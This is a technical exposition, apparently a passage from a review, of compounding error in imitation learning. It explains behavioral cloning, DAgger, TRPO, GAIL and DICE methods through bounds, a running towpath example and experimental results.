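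If the demonstrator always gets back on course within five steps, u is at most 5 and the bound uTε grows only in proportion to T, however long the learner would take to recover by itself. Even if the demonstrator never recovers completely, u can be small if the effect of the error fades. For example, an effect that starts at 1 and shrinks by a fifth at every step adds up to 5. If the cost counts disagreements with the demonstrator, u is at most 1, because there are no further disagreements once the demonstrator takes over.

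In the canal case, by contrast, the demonstrator can't get out either, so a fall at the first step loses all T steps and u = T. The bound uTε then becomes T²ε, and Foster and colleagues note that DAgger has the same quadratic dependence on task length as cloning.

The earlier rider falls in with probability 0.001 per step. On a ride of 1,000 steps, the true expected loss is 368 steps, while cloning's limit is 1,000 and DAgger's is 632. DAgger's limit is lower because a rider in the water has no more choices to get wrong, which reduces the error rate on the rider's own states to 0.00063. Both limits allow the rider to lose most of the ride, and labels for states in the water would teach the rider nothing. More labels for the moments just before a fall could make falls rarer by lowering ε, but they would not change u.

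Using one number u for every error is crude. In a variant of DAgger that Ross and Bagnell published in 2014, the demonstrator's labels are estimates of how much loss would follow each action if the demonstrator then took over. Bagnell describes this, roughly, as how hard it would be for the demonstrator to recover. The learner can then treat an unnecessary ring of the bell as harmless and a swerve toward the water as serious, whereas ordinary DAgger counts each as one error. Bagnell warns that the variant can need far more data and computation.

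### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the learner steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space. The learner used a linear formula to compute a steering angle from a 25 by 19 pixel color image five times a second. A human player supplied about 1,000 labels in each of 20 rounds, and each round was one lap.

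The cloned policy fell off the track as often after 20 laps of demonstrations as after a few, about three or four times per lap according to Bagnell. SMILe still fell about twice per lap at the end of training. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. Bagnell adds that a linear formula was adequate for the task and that cloning's error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so neither a weak learner nor overfitting explains the falls. The demonstration laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovery. The game also puts a fallen kart back in the center of the track, so a fall has little effect on later driving and u stays small. DAgger's theoretical advantage is greatest in tasks like this.

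In Super Mario Bros., the learner controlled four buttons to run and jump through randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, with a limit of 60 seconds. The demonstrator was a planning program that used the game's internal state to calculate the exact consequences of future actions. Each method received 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle, and adding more recordings didn't help.

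DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the demonstrator controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when the demonstrator's share of control halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that shared control helped by freeing Mario when he was stuck at obstacles, which gave the learner more varied data. But the difference is under 2%, and 3,030 is the best result from nine rates of decrease, so it is weak evidence for sharing control. When the demonstrator's share fell by only 10% per round, the learner improved much more slowly and was still improving at the end. The demonstrator was still choosing about 13.5% of the actions in round 20, so the learner was training on states that it would often not have reached alone.

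The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous predicted letter to help predict the next. The data contained about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters. Ross and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

| Method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter separately | 82% |
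| Supervised, with the correct previous letter in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the learner's own previous letter in training | 85.5% |

DAgger removed about 12% of the supervised method's errors, a much smaller improvement than in the kart game. Errors have less opportunity to build up here because the average word has about eight letters and the previous prediction supplies only 26 of the 154 inputs. The rest come from the image, so earlier mistakes don't affect them. SEARN, an older sequence-prediction method that also trains on its own predictions, did about as well as DAgger on this task but worse on Mario.

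The games show that cloning failed because states were missing from its training data. They don't test the growth rates in the theory, because none of the three experiments varied only the length of the task.

### When the demonstrator is a person

In the Mario experiment, the planner could label any number of states, and Mario's deaths did no harm. DAgger is harder to use with human demonstrators, who get tired, and real vehicles, which crashes can damage. Bagnell reports that DAgger trained a small drone to fly between trees almost as well as the human pilot whose commands it learned from. Labels couldn't prevent the remaining crashes, which happened because the drone had a narrow field of view and no memory. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

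People are also worse at labeling than at driving. A driver turns the wheel, sees the effect and adjusts. In DAgger the wheel has no effect, so the person must make quick corrections without seeing whether they work. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* calls this cognitively challenging and considers it impractical in many settings to ask people for labels live. If a person labels worse than they drive, DAgger imitates the worse policy, and its guarantee is weaker because it compares the learner with a demonstrator who acts as the labels indicate.

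In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the learner drives while a person watches. If the person sees danger, they take over, drive back to a safe position and return control, and the learner trains on what they did in the meantime. The controls respond normally while the person drives, and the learner has less opportunity to crash. However, the person has to notice the danger in time, and the learner's states before the takeover receive no labels. The learner may therefore become good at escaping from bad positions without learning to avoid them. DAgger's proof also doesn't carry over directly, because its ε is an average over all of the learner's states.

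In DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, the demonstrator, not the learner, does all the driving during data collection. The system adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands before they reach the vehicle, but records the commands the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the vehicle slightly off course, and the demonstrator's corrections become examples of recovery. Laskey and colleagues adjust the noise to resemble the errors the learner is likely to make. Pomerleau's shifted images also provided examples of recovery, but DART gets them from real driving and needs no formula for the corrections. The vehicle still goes off course, though, and beside a canal even a small disturbance can be dangerous.

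*Feedback in Imitation Learning* gives a result that helps to explain why noise works. Suppose the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. Averaging over the learner's states instead of the demonstrator's then multiplies each state's weight by at most C, so the error rate rises at most C-fold and cloning's extra cost is at most uTCε. In the grass example, C is infinite because the demonstrator never visits the grass. If noise makes 1% of the demonstrator's actions wrong, the demonstrator spends 1% of its time on the grass, and C is 16.7 for the cloned rider and 1.04 for the rider who has learned to steer back. A modest overlap in occupancy is therefore enough for cloning's error on recorded states to bound its error on the learner's own states.

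Asking the demonstrator for labels also takes time. The kart experiment used about 20,000 human labels, or just over an hour of steering at five labels a second, and a harder task could need far more. A program with access to a simulator's exact state can replace the person, as the planner did in the Mario experiment, and in on-policy distillation one language model labels the output of another. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* proposes ALICE, a method that needs no new labels. ALICE runs the learner in a simulator to see which states the learner visits, then adjusts the training on existing demonstrations to match. This requires a finite C, since no adjustment can create examples of a state that the demonstrator never visited.

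Whether the extra labels are worth collecting depends on the task. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues that they are necessary when the demonstrator never visits some of the learner's states and no available policy can copy the demonstrator exactly. If an exact copy is possible, enough ordinary demonstrations are sufficient, and the paper found that this was why cloning performed very well on the standard benchmarks. Foster and colleagues cite nine successful uses of interactive imitation between 2013 and 2024, including HG-DAgger, but note that learning from fixed recordings remains the dominant approach because access to a demonstrator during training can be expensive or impossible.

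## 2015 to 2020: limiting each step, or matching the visited states directly

DAgger needs a demonstrator who can label new states throughout training. Two later methods don't need these labels to control which states the learner visits. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, limits how much the learner's actions change in each state, which indirectly limits how much its occupancy measure changes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, compares the learner's occupancy measure with the demonstrator's and reduces the difference directly.

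### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, studied how far a reinforcement learner can safely change its policy in one update. By the performance difference lemma, the change in total discounted reward depends on the new policy's advantage over the old one in the states that the *new* policy visits. The learner has no data on those states yet, so it uses the old policy's states instead. Write A(s) for the average advantage, over the old policy, of the new policy's actions in state s. Then

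true change = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ μ_new(s) A(s)

estimated change = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ μ_old(s) A(s)

The estimate is wrong only to the extent that the two occupancy measures differ. Let α be the largest per-step TV between the policies in any state, and let ε be the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action. The old policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so A(s) comes entirely from the difference in action probabilities and can't exceed 2αε in size. By the bound on state occupancy derived earlier, the absolute differences between μ_new and μ_old add up to at most 2γα/(1−γ). Multiplying these limits gives

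error of the estimate ≤ 4εγ/(1−γ)² · α²

which is the bound that Schulman and colleagues prove. Kakade and Langford had an earlier version for new policies that mix the old policy with another one. The error shrinks with the square of α, while the estimated gain shrinks only in proportion to α, so a small enough step in a promising direction is always an improvement.

TV² is never more than the KL divergence, so the largest per-step KL in any state can replace α². A learner that maximizes the estimated change minus 4εγ/(1−γ)² times this KL never gets worse, provided its advantages are exact. The penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon, and Schulman and colleagues note that it would make the steps very small in practice.

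In the towpath example, the penalty allows only a very small update. Suppose the rider who leaves the path with probability 0.01 trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for every step on the path and γ = 0.99. The rider's total discounted reward is about 50, and the largest advantage in absolute value is −49, for leaving. The penalty factor is then about 1.95 million, and the best update under this penalty lowers the probability of leaving from 0.01 to 0.009987.

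TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence. A separate limit for every state would create too many constraints, so the algorithm limits the average KL over the states the old policy visits. Schulman and colleagues found that this worked about as well as limiting the KL in every state. With the average limit, rewards tended to rise steadily as simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, and as programs learned to play Atari games from screen images.

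A common limit is 0.01, which Xu and colleagues used in their imitation experiments. On the towpath, this limit lets the rider cut the probability of leaving from 0.01 to 0.0005 in one update, which raises the total reward from 50 to 95. But if noisy data made leaving look attractive, the same limit would let the probability rise to 0.044, and the share of time on the path would fall from 50% to 19%.

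*Trust Region Policy Optimization* offered the average limit as a heuristic. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied a guarantee for it. If the average KL is at most δ, Pinsker's inequality limits the average per-step TV to √(δ/2), and the argument above then limits the loss in total reward to

√(2δ) · γε′/(1−γ)²

where ε′ is the largest average advantage, in size, in any state. For the update that raised the rider's reward from 50 to 95, this allows a loss of about 660, although the total reward can never fall below 0 or exceed 100. The guarantee is valid, but at this horizon it is far too loose to explain why TRPO works.

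The limit also applies to each update separately. Xu and colleagues collected 3 million steps of experience in batches of 1,000, enough for about 3,000 updates. Each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, so the learner can end up very far from its initial policy. Keeping a learner near one fixed policy requires a limit measured from that policy throughout training.

### The KL divergence between whole trajectories

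Adding up the per-step KL divergences instead of averaging them gives a much better idea of how far the states can shift. Under a policy π, the probability of a trajectory is

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

For a second policy π′ in the same environment, the starting probability d₀ and the transition probabilities P are identical. They cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other, which leaves only the ratios of action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the trajectories of π gives

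KL(trajectories of π ‖ trajectories of π′) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π′(·|sₜ) ) ]

where π generates the states sₜ. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It is an exact equality, and it holds however complicated the environment is. The KL penalty used in training language models is a sum of this kind.

For the discounted version, suppose again that the ride ends with probability 1−γ after every step. The chance of ending is the same under both policies, so it cancels too. Step t happens with probability γᵗ, so the right-hand side becomes a discounted sum, equal to 1/(1−γ) times the average per-step KL over π's occupancy.

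The occupancy measure is the distribution of the *last* state and action of such a ride. Somebody who sees only the last step has less information for telling two policies apart than somebody who sees the whole ride, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. Therefore

KL(μ‖μ′) ≤ discounted sum of per-step KLs = average per-step KL / (1−γ)

The figures below are for the two riders on the towpath, with γ = 0.99 and the learner's distribution as the first argument of the divergence. A nat is the unit of KL divergence with the natural logarithm.

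| Quantity | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Average per-step KL over the learner's states | 0.0071 |
| Discounted sum of per-step KLs | 0.71 |
| KL between state-action occupancies | 0.56 |

The occupancy figure is below the sum because you can't tell from the last step of a ride that ends in the water when the rider fell in. The learner spends half its discounted time in the canal and the demonstrator only 9%, even though the average is only 0.0071. The same average would be harmless in a two-step task. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the TV between occupancies stays below 0.1 only if the sum is at most 0.02, which means an average of at most 0.0002 for γ = 0.99 and 0.00002 for γ = 0.999.

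A small sum of per-step action divergences guarantees a small shift in occupancy, but the shift can also be small when the sum is large. Suppose the demonstrator rings the bell on 10% of steps and the learner on 50%, and they ride identically otherwise. The sum is 51 nats, but the KL between their state-action occupancies is 0.51 nats, and their state occupancies are the same.

The chain rule also improves the guarantee for behavioral cloning. Cloning maximizes the log-probability of the recorded actions, summed over each demonstration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the demonstrator's trajectory distribution to the learner's. So although cloning compares actions one state at a time, the summed objective controls the divergence between whole trajectories.

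On the towpath, the earlier limit of 5.5 on the return gap came from taking the square root in Pinsker's inequality and then multiplying by the horizon of 100. Applying the inequality to the sum, 0.61, lowers the limit to 0.55 because the factor of 100 is then inside the square root. The true gap is 0.407. For the fork example of Xu and colleagues, the chain rule lowers their limit on the gap in total reward from 295 to 14.8, against an actual gap of 9.9. In general, the chain rule reduces the exponent on the effective horizon in their KL bound from 2 to 3/2.

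### From inferred rewards to matched occupancy

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) arrived at occupancy matching through inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a cost function under which the demonstrator's behavior is better than any other, then trains a policy to minimize it. Because the inferred cost applies to whole trajectories, compounding error is less of a problem than in cloning. But many of these methods are slow because each new estimate of the cost requires another round of reinforcement learning.

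Ho and Ermon showed that if the cost function can take any form, this procedure produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Where the learner goes more often than the demonstrator, the inferred cost rises until the learner goes there less, and the procedure reaches equilibrium only when the two occupancy measures agree. An algorithm that needs only the policy, and not the costs, can therefore try to match the occupancy measures directly.

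The proof optimizes over occupancy measures instead of policies. This works because policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one to one, apart from choices in states that the policy never reaches. A measure is valid if it has no negative values and satisfies the balance equation from the discussion of cloning. These conditions are linear, so the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. On the towpath, averaging the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancies puts 70.6% of the time on the path. A rider who leaves with probability 0.0042 produces that occupancy, although the average of the two leaving probabilities is 0.0055. Expected cost is also linear in the occupancy measure, so problems that are awkward to solve over policies become convex over occupancies.

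Exact matching is useless in practice because a few thousand recorded steps cover only a tiny part of a large state space. The recorded share of time is zero everywhere else, so a learner that matched the shares exactly would have to avoid every state and action missing from the recordings, including many that would appear in further recordings of the same demonstrator. Ho and Ermon therefore replace the exact match with a smooth penalty on the difference between the learner's shares and the recorded ones.

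Older methods, known as apprenticeship learning, also avoid exact matching, by comparing only a few features. Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, requires the learner's average features to match the demonstrator's. A rider might have to match the demonstrator's average speed and distance from the water, but matching these may not help if the real aim is to avoid waking people on the boats. Ho and Ermon explain that such methods can fail to imitate whenever no combination of the chosen features explains the demonstrator's behavior. Their own algorithm uses a neural network to find the differences between the learner and the demonstrator.

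### The discriminator as an estimate of a density ratio

GAIL trains two networks against each other. The *discriminator* receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. The policy receives a reward for state-action pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. In each round:

1. The learner acts in the environment and records its states and actions.
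2. The discriminator trains to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step, using the discriminator's output as its reward.

Step 3 often uses TRPO, so that one round can't change the policy too much. Limiting the change in actions is compatible with matching occupancy, because the limit is on how far the learner moves from its previous policy, while the matching reduces its distance from the demonstrator.

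In the form given by Xu and colleagues, the discriminator maximizes the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1−D) over the demonstrator's. For a single pair (s, a), this means maximizing

μ(s, a) · log D + μ′(s, a) · log(1−D)

where μ is the learner's occupancy and μ′ the demonstrator's. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s, a) = μ(s, a) / ( μ(s, a) + μ′(s, a) )

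and hence D/(1−D) = μ/μ′. The odds that the discriminator gives are the ratio of the two occupancy measures. This is the central trick, because estimating either occupancy measure directly is very hard in a large state space, whereas telling two sets of examples apart is an ordinary classification problem.

Substituting the best D back into the objective gives 2·JS(μ, μ′) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences of μ and μ′ from their equal mixture, and it is finite even when the two distributions don't overlap. With a perfect discriminator, the best policy therefore minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the full objective as this divergence minus a multiple of the policy's entropy, a term that favors random choices where the demonstrations don't determine the action.

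On the towpath, a perfect discriminator gives D = 0.35 for staying on the path and D = 0.85 for leaving it and for every step in the water. With −log D as the reward, the learner gets 1.04 for each step it stays on the path and 0.17 for each step in the water. It therefore learns that leaving the path means losing the higher rewards it would have received on later steps. The cloning loss treats each recorded action as a separate example, so it doesn't account for how an action affects later steps.

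### Linear and quadratic bounds

Xu and colleagues compare the guarantees for the two objectives. Let κ be the average KL divergence that cloning minimizes, and let rewards lie between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ. Their limits on the gap in total discounted reward are

cloning: 2√2 · Rₘₐₓ/(1−γ)² · √κ

GAIL: 2√2 · Rₘₐₓ/(1−γ) · √JS(μ, μ′)

The behavioral cloning bound is quadratic in the effective horizon, while the GAIL bound is linear. Similar linear bounds hold for KL and chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures.

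Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, trace the difference to the two factors of 1/(1−γ) in the cloning bound. The first comes from the step from actions to states, and the second from the step from states to total reward. Occupancy matching measures the error after the first step, so only the second factor remains. With the scaled return, that factor disappears too. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two riders' occupancy measures is 0.109, so the gap in return is at most √(2 × 0.109) = 0.47.

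Xu and colleagues point out that these formulas don't show that GAIL will do better than cloning. The quantities under the square roots are different, and a long horizon makes a small occupancy divergence harder to reach, so some of the difficulty has moved from the bound into the training objective. But GAIL can measure and reduce this objective, while cloning can't because it trains without observing which states its policy visits.

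Park and Yang attribute the advantage of adversarial imitation to this extra information, not to a better loss function. A result from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour supports this view. They study inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the formulation GAIL builds on, and show that with unlimited demonstrations it is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions over the policies that its reward functions can produce. In a deterministic environment, the equivalence also holds for a finite number of demonstrations. The approaches therefore differ largely in which policies they consider and what information about the environment they use.

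The GAIL bound of Xu and colleagues is proportional to the horizon, but its sampling error shrinks only as 1/√m for m recorded pairs. Their cloning bound grows with the square of the horizon, but its sampling error shrinks faster, as 1/m. Doubling the horizon while keeping the same total gap therefore takes four times as many pairs under either bound. Halving the gap at a fixed horizon takes twice as many pairs for cloning and four times as many for GAIL. The comparison favors cloning somewhat, because its bound assumes that one of the candidate policies copies the demonstrator exactly. Still, the linear bound is not evidence that GAIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning as tasks get longer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make a similar observation about earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, and prove the faster rate of 1/n for n demonstrations when the reward is a linear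 combination of known features.

### Results with three demonstrations

Ho and Ermon report that GAIL beat the competing methods by a wide margin on simulated control tasks, with various amounts of demonstration data. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon more directly. They gave each method three demonstrations of 1,000 steps on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. They then compared total discounted reward for three discount factors, averaging over three training runs. As a percentage of the demonstrator's reward, the results were:

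| Robot | γ | Cloning | GAIL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.9 | 38% | 18% | 76% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 27% | 49% | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.999 | 13% | 81% | 91% |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 56% | 95% | 100% |
| Hopper | 0.999 | 18% | 98% | 86% |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 105% | 99% | 100% |
| Walker2d | 0.99 | 71% | 98% | 100% |
| Walker2d | 0.999 | 32% | 92% | 94% |

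Cloning does well over about ten steps on two of the robots and badly over hundreds of steps on all three. GAIL earns most of the demonstrator's reward at the longest horizon. At the shortest horizon, it scores slightly below cloning on Hopper and Walker2d and well below it on HalfCheetah, so matching occupancy has no general advantage when errors have little time to accumulate. DAgger also does well, but it uses about 20,000 additional labels from the demonstrator.

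The figures fit the quadratic and linear bounds only roughly. Because episodes stop after 1,000 steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the effective horizon from 100 to about 632, a factor of 6.3. The gap in total reward would therefore grow 6.3-fold if it were linear in the horizon and 40-fold if it were quadratic. For cloning, it grew 9-fold on HalfCheetah, 15-fold on Hopper and 21-fold on Walker2d, all between those two values. For GAIL, it grew about 3-fold on HalfCheetah and 4-fold on Hopper, but 30-fold on Walker2d, where the gap started very small and the final results varied a lot between runs. Three runs per method are too few to establish a growth rate, but they leave little doubt that cloning from three demonstrations fails over long episodes.

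Other methods that compare occupancies performed worse. At γ = 0.999, two apprenticeship learning methods that match features earned negative rewards on HalfCheetah. A variant of GAIL with a different distance averaged about half the demonstrator's reward on Hopper, with a standard deviation of more than two-thirds of that average. Matching occupancy helps only if the method compares the right aspects of behavior and its training is stable.

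### The costs of occupancy matching

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it used 3,000 recorded steps from the demonstrator and 3 million steps of its own. In a simulator, this practice takes only computing time. But a learner riding a real bicycle beside a canal has to fall in before the discriminator can identify the water as somewhere only the learner goes.

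Training is also delicate, because the reward changes whenever the discriminator does. In their variant of GAIL, Xu and colleagues had to center and rescale the rewards in every round to keep them from fluctuating. They also added a penalty on abrupt changes in the discriminator's output between similar inputs. A moderate penalty worked better than none or a very strong one.

This reflects a trade-off in their theory. A discriminator with too much freedom can memorize the few recorded pairs and reject everything else, including good behavior, while one with too little may miss important differences. At the extreme, a discriminator that gives the same output for every input cannot distinguish any two policies, so a learner that never leaves the canal gets a perfect score.

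Zhu and colleagues describe a further difficulty that arises early in training. An untrained learner may visit states that the demonstrator never visits. The discriminator then identifies the learner's pairs with near certainty, so D is close to 1 for all of them and the reward is almost the same everywhere. A rider one meter from the path and another a hundred meters away both learn only that they are off it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, log 2, in both cases.

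One alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is smaller for the rider one meter away, so it can show the learner which way to go. However, it needs a sensible measure of distance between states, because a meter along the path and a meter toward the water have very different consequences.

### Matching occupancy from recordings alone

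Some methods avoid practice in the real environment by first learning a model of it. Park and Yang train a model on a large set of recordings, which may include poor behavior, and then run adversarial imitation inside the model. In their bound, the term that depends on the number of demonstrations is linear in the horizon, and the quadratic factor applies to the model's prediction errors instead. Recordings of poor behavior can reduce those errors just as effectively as recordings of good behavior, as long as together they cover the situations the learner will meet. In Park and Yang's experiments on simulated robots, the method always beat cloning when demonstrations were scarce.

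Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to the environment model. When a model predicts one step at a time, its errors compound because each prediction becomes the input for the next. They trained models of their three simulated robots on 20 recorded trajectories each, either by cloning the transitions or by training against a discriminator. The models trained against a discriminator estimated a policy's total reward more accurately on all three robots.

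Methods in the DICE family (short for "distribution correction estimation") need neither practice nor a full model. They start from a fixed set of recordings with occupancy measure d_U and look for a correction ratio

w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_U(s, a)

where d is the occupancy measure of the policy they want. Averaging any quantity over the recordings with weights w then gives its average under the new policy. To turn recordings of the towpath demonstrator into an estimate for the learner, for instance, one would count every step in the water 5.5 times and every step of staying on the path 0.55 times. A DICE method does this for a policy that has never acted. It chooses the weights to bring d close to a target, and it imposes the balance equation so that d belongs to a policy that could actually exist. Discriminators supply the necessary density ratios, as in GAIL.

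A recent example is *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), designed for cases where no demonstrator is both safe and fast. It learns from safe but perhaps slow demonstrations, fast but perhaps unsafe ones, and a larger set of unlabeled recordings. Earlier DICE methods would penalize divergence between the learner's occupancy and the safe demonstrator's. Seo and colleagues object that this also makes the learner copy the safe demonstrator's slowness. DexDICE instead minimizes the KL divergence from the fast demonstrator's occupancy, while restricting the learner to state-action pairs that the safe demonstrator also visits. In tests on a benchmark for safe offline learning and on a real mobile robot, it did substantially better than the methods they compared it with.

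This condition restricts which states the learner may visit but not how often. It rules out the canal completely if the safe cyclists never fall in. But if they fall in once in a thousand steps, as the demonstrator on the towpath does, the condition permits the water and doesn't limit the time spent there. A divergence between occupancy measures would reflect any difference between the time the learner spends in the water and the time the cyclists do.

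Like ALICE, all DICE methods need the recordings to cover the states that the new policy will visit, because the correction ratio is undefined where d_U is zero. GAIL can fill such gaps by running the policy in the missing states, but this requires all the practice that DICE avoids.

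## 2020 to 2026: how much compounding is unavoidable

By 2020 there were three known ways to avoid cloning's quadratic bound: new labels from the demonstrator, practice in the environment, or demonstrations that already cover the states the learner will visit. Each requires more than a plain set of demonstrations, so it matters whether they are necessary. The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given, so it doesn't determine how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach that rate, or whether a better algorithm could lose less reward with the same demonstrations.

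### The least that any algorithm must lose

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied tasks with S states and T steps in which the demonstrator may act differently at different steps. They proved that for any algorithm with n demonstrations, there is a task on which it loses total reward of at least the order of

ST²/n

This holds even if the demonstrator never acts at random, and even if the learner spends n episodes acting for itself and asking the demonstrator what to do, as in DAgger. So in the worst case, error still grows with the square of the horizon when the learner has labels for its own states.

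A towpath with many junctions shows why. Suppose each step brings the rider to a junction drawn at random from a long list. At each junction, one turn continues along the path and the other leads into the canal. If a junction has probability 1/n of appearing at a given step, there is about a 37% chance that none of the n demonstrations includes it at that step. The learner then has to guess, because it doesn't know which way the demonstrator would turn or where each turn leads. It can ask the demonstrator only about junctions it reaches, and it reaches the rare ones no more often than the demonstrator does.

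Cloning matches this limit up to a constant factor. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator is in a certain state at a certain step. All n demonstrations miss that state with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so the state adds at most p(1−p)ⁿ to the error rate at that step, which is at most 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Summing over all S states gives an error rate of at most S/(en), so by the T²ε bound the loss is at most ST²/(en). With 50 states and 1,000 steps, guaranteeing a loss of at most 100 steps by this formula takes about 184,000 demonstrations.

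Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic loss is much easier than this, since cloning copies the demonstrator perfectly after one recorded trajectory. The example shows how much loss a given error rate can cause, but not that a learner must make that many errors.

Knowing the dynamics does help. If the learner knows where every action leads, for instance from an accurate simulator, it can use an algorithm called MIMIC-MD. This copies the demonstrator exactly in the states that the recordings cover. Elsewhere it chooses actions that bring its distribution of states as close as possible to the demonstrator's. For a demonstrator that never acts at random, the loss is at most of the order of the smaller of

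T√(S/n) and ST^(3/2)/n

The first expression is linear in T but shrinks slowly as demonstrations are added, and the second becomes smaller once n exceeds ST. In the example with 50 states, ignoring constants, MIMIC-MD needs about a hundredth as many demonstrations as cloning. It combines the two measures by matching actions where the demonstrations record them and occupancy elsewhere. The paper's best lower bound for known dynamics is ST/n, so further improvement may be possible. The paper does not prove that knowing the dynamics helps when demonstrators act at random.

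### Three regimes of difficulty

A worst-case result describes the hardest tasks, which may differ from the ones people work on. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* sorts tasks into three regimes, assuming unlimited data.

| Regime | Can the learner copy the demonstrator exactly? | Does the demonstrator visit all the learner's states? | What is enough to avoid quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Demonstrations |
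| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | New labels from the demonstrator |

In the middle regime, the earlier bound of uTCε applies to cloning. Here u is the loss from one wrong action, and C limits how much more often the learner visits a state than the demonstrator does. This bound is smaller than T²ε only if uC is smaller than T. The paper speculates that many real tasks belong in this regime.

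The paper's example of failure is a self-driving car that receives its own previous action as an input. Suppose a human driver switches between throttle and brake once every 100 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only 1% of the recorded steps, but once it brakes, it will never move again. Earlier researchers had described this as a failure to identify the causes of the driver's actions. The paper argues that the problem is covariate shift, because the data include every relevant variable and a sufficiently flexible learner with enough varied recordings would learn when to release the brake.

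The standard benchmarks on which the paper found cloning so successful, including those that Ho and Ermon used, are in the easy regime. A good score on them is weak evidence of how well a method will do on tasks where compounding error is severe. Cloning's failures in earlier experiments were not necessarily mistakes, since a learner with only three demonstrations can fail even on an easy task.

### One error budget for the whole ride

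Foster and colleagues worked out how much data behavior cloning needs in the easy regime, and found that this amount depends far less on the horizon than the quadratic bound suggests.

The main argument is simplest for a demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state. The learner chooses among K candidate policies, including the demonstrator's, and the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and R. An episode in which the learner would disagree with the demonstrator at least once loses at most R, however long it is and however many errors it contains.

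Suppose a candidate would spoil a proportion ρ of the demonstrator's rides. The probability that it nevertheless matches all n recorded rides is (1−ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). With K candidates, the probability that any policy this bad survives is at most K·e^(−ρn). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

ρ = log(K/δ)/n

So with probability at least 1−δ, a policy that fits all the recordings spoils no more than this proportion of rides, and

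gap in total reward ≤ R · log(K/δ)/n

The number of steps doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

The argument still needs one step, because it counts spoiled rides among the demonstrator's rides, while the learner loses reward on its own. Switching from the demonstrator's states to the learner's introduces the factor T when errors are measured per step, but adds no such factor when whole rides are counted. Both policies choose the same actions throughout a ride without any disagreement, so such a ride is equally likely under either policy. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore also the same under both.

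In practice, learners rarely fit every recorded action exactly. They minimize the log loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded actions summed over each ride, which measures the divergence between whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues use the *squared Hellinger distance* for this, defined as

D²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

"Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?" (2024) compares the trajectory distributions of the learned policy and the demonstrator using squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 2 and so stays finite where KL divergence may not. The paper considers a learner that has n demonstrated trajectories and a class of K policies that includes the demonstrator's. It shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the policy with the lowest log loss has a squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator's trajectory distribution of at most 2·log(K/δ)/n.

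To convert this into lost reward, we compare the two distributions on the event that at least one action disagrees with the demonstrator. This event has probability ρ under the learner and zero under the demonstrator, so D² ≥ 2 − 2√(1−ρ) ≥ ρ. The gap in total reward is therefore at most R·D². Foster and colleagues prove this bound with 4R in place of R, which doesn't change the growth rate. Squaring the distance matters because a bound in terms of TV would shrink only as 1/√n.

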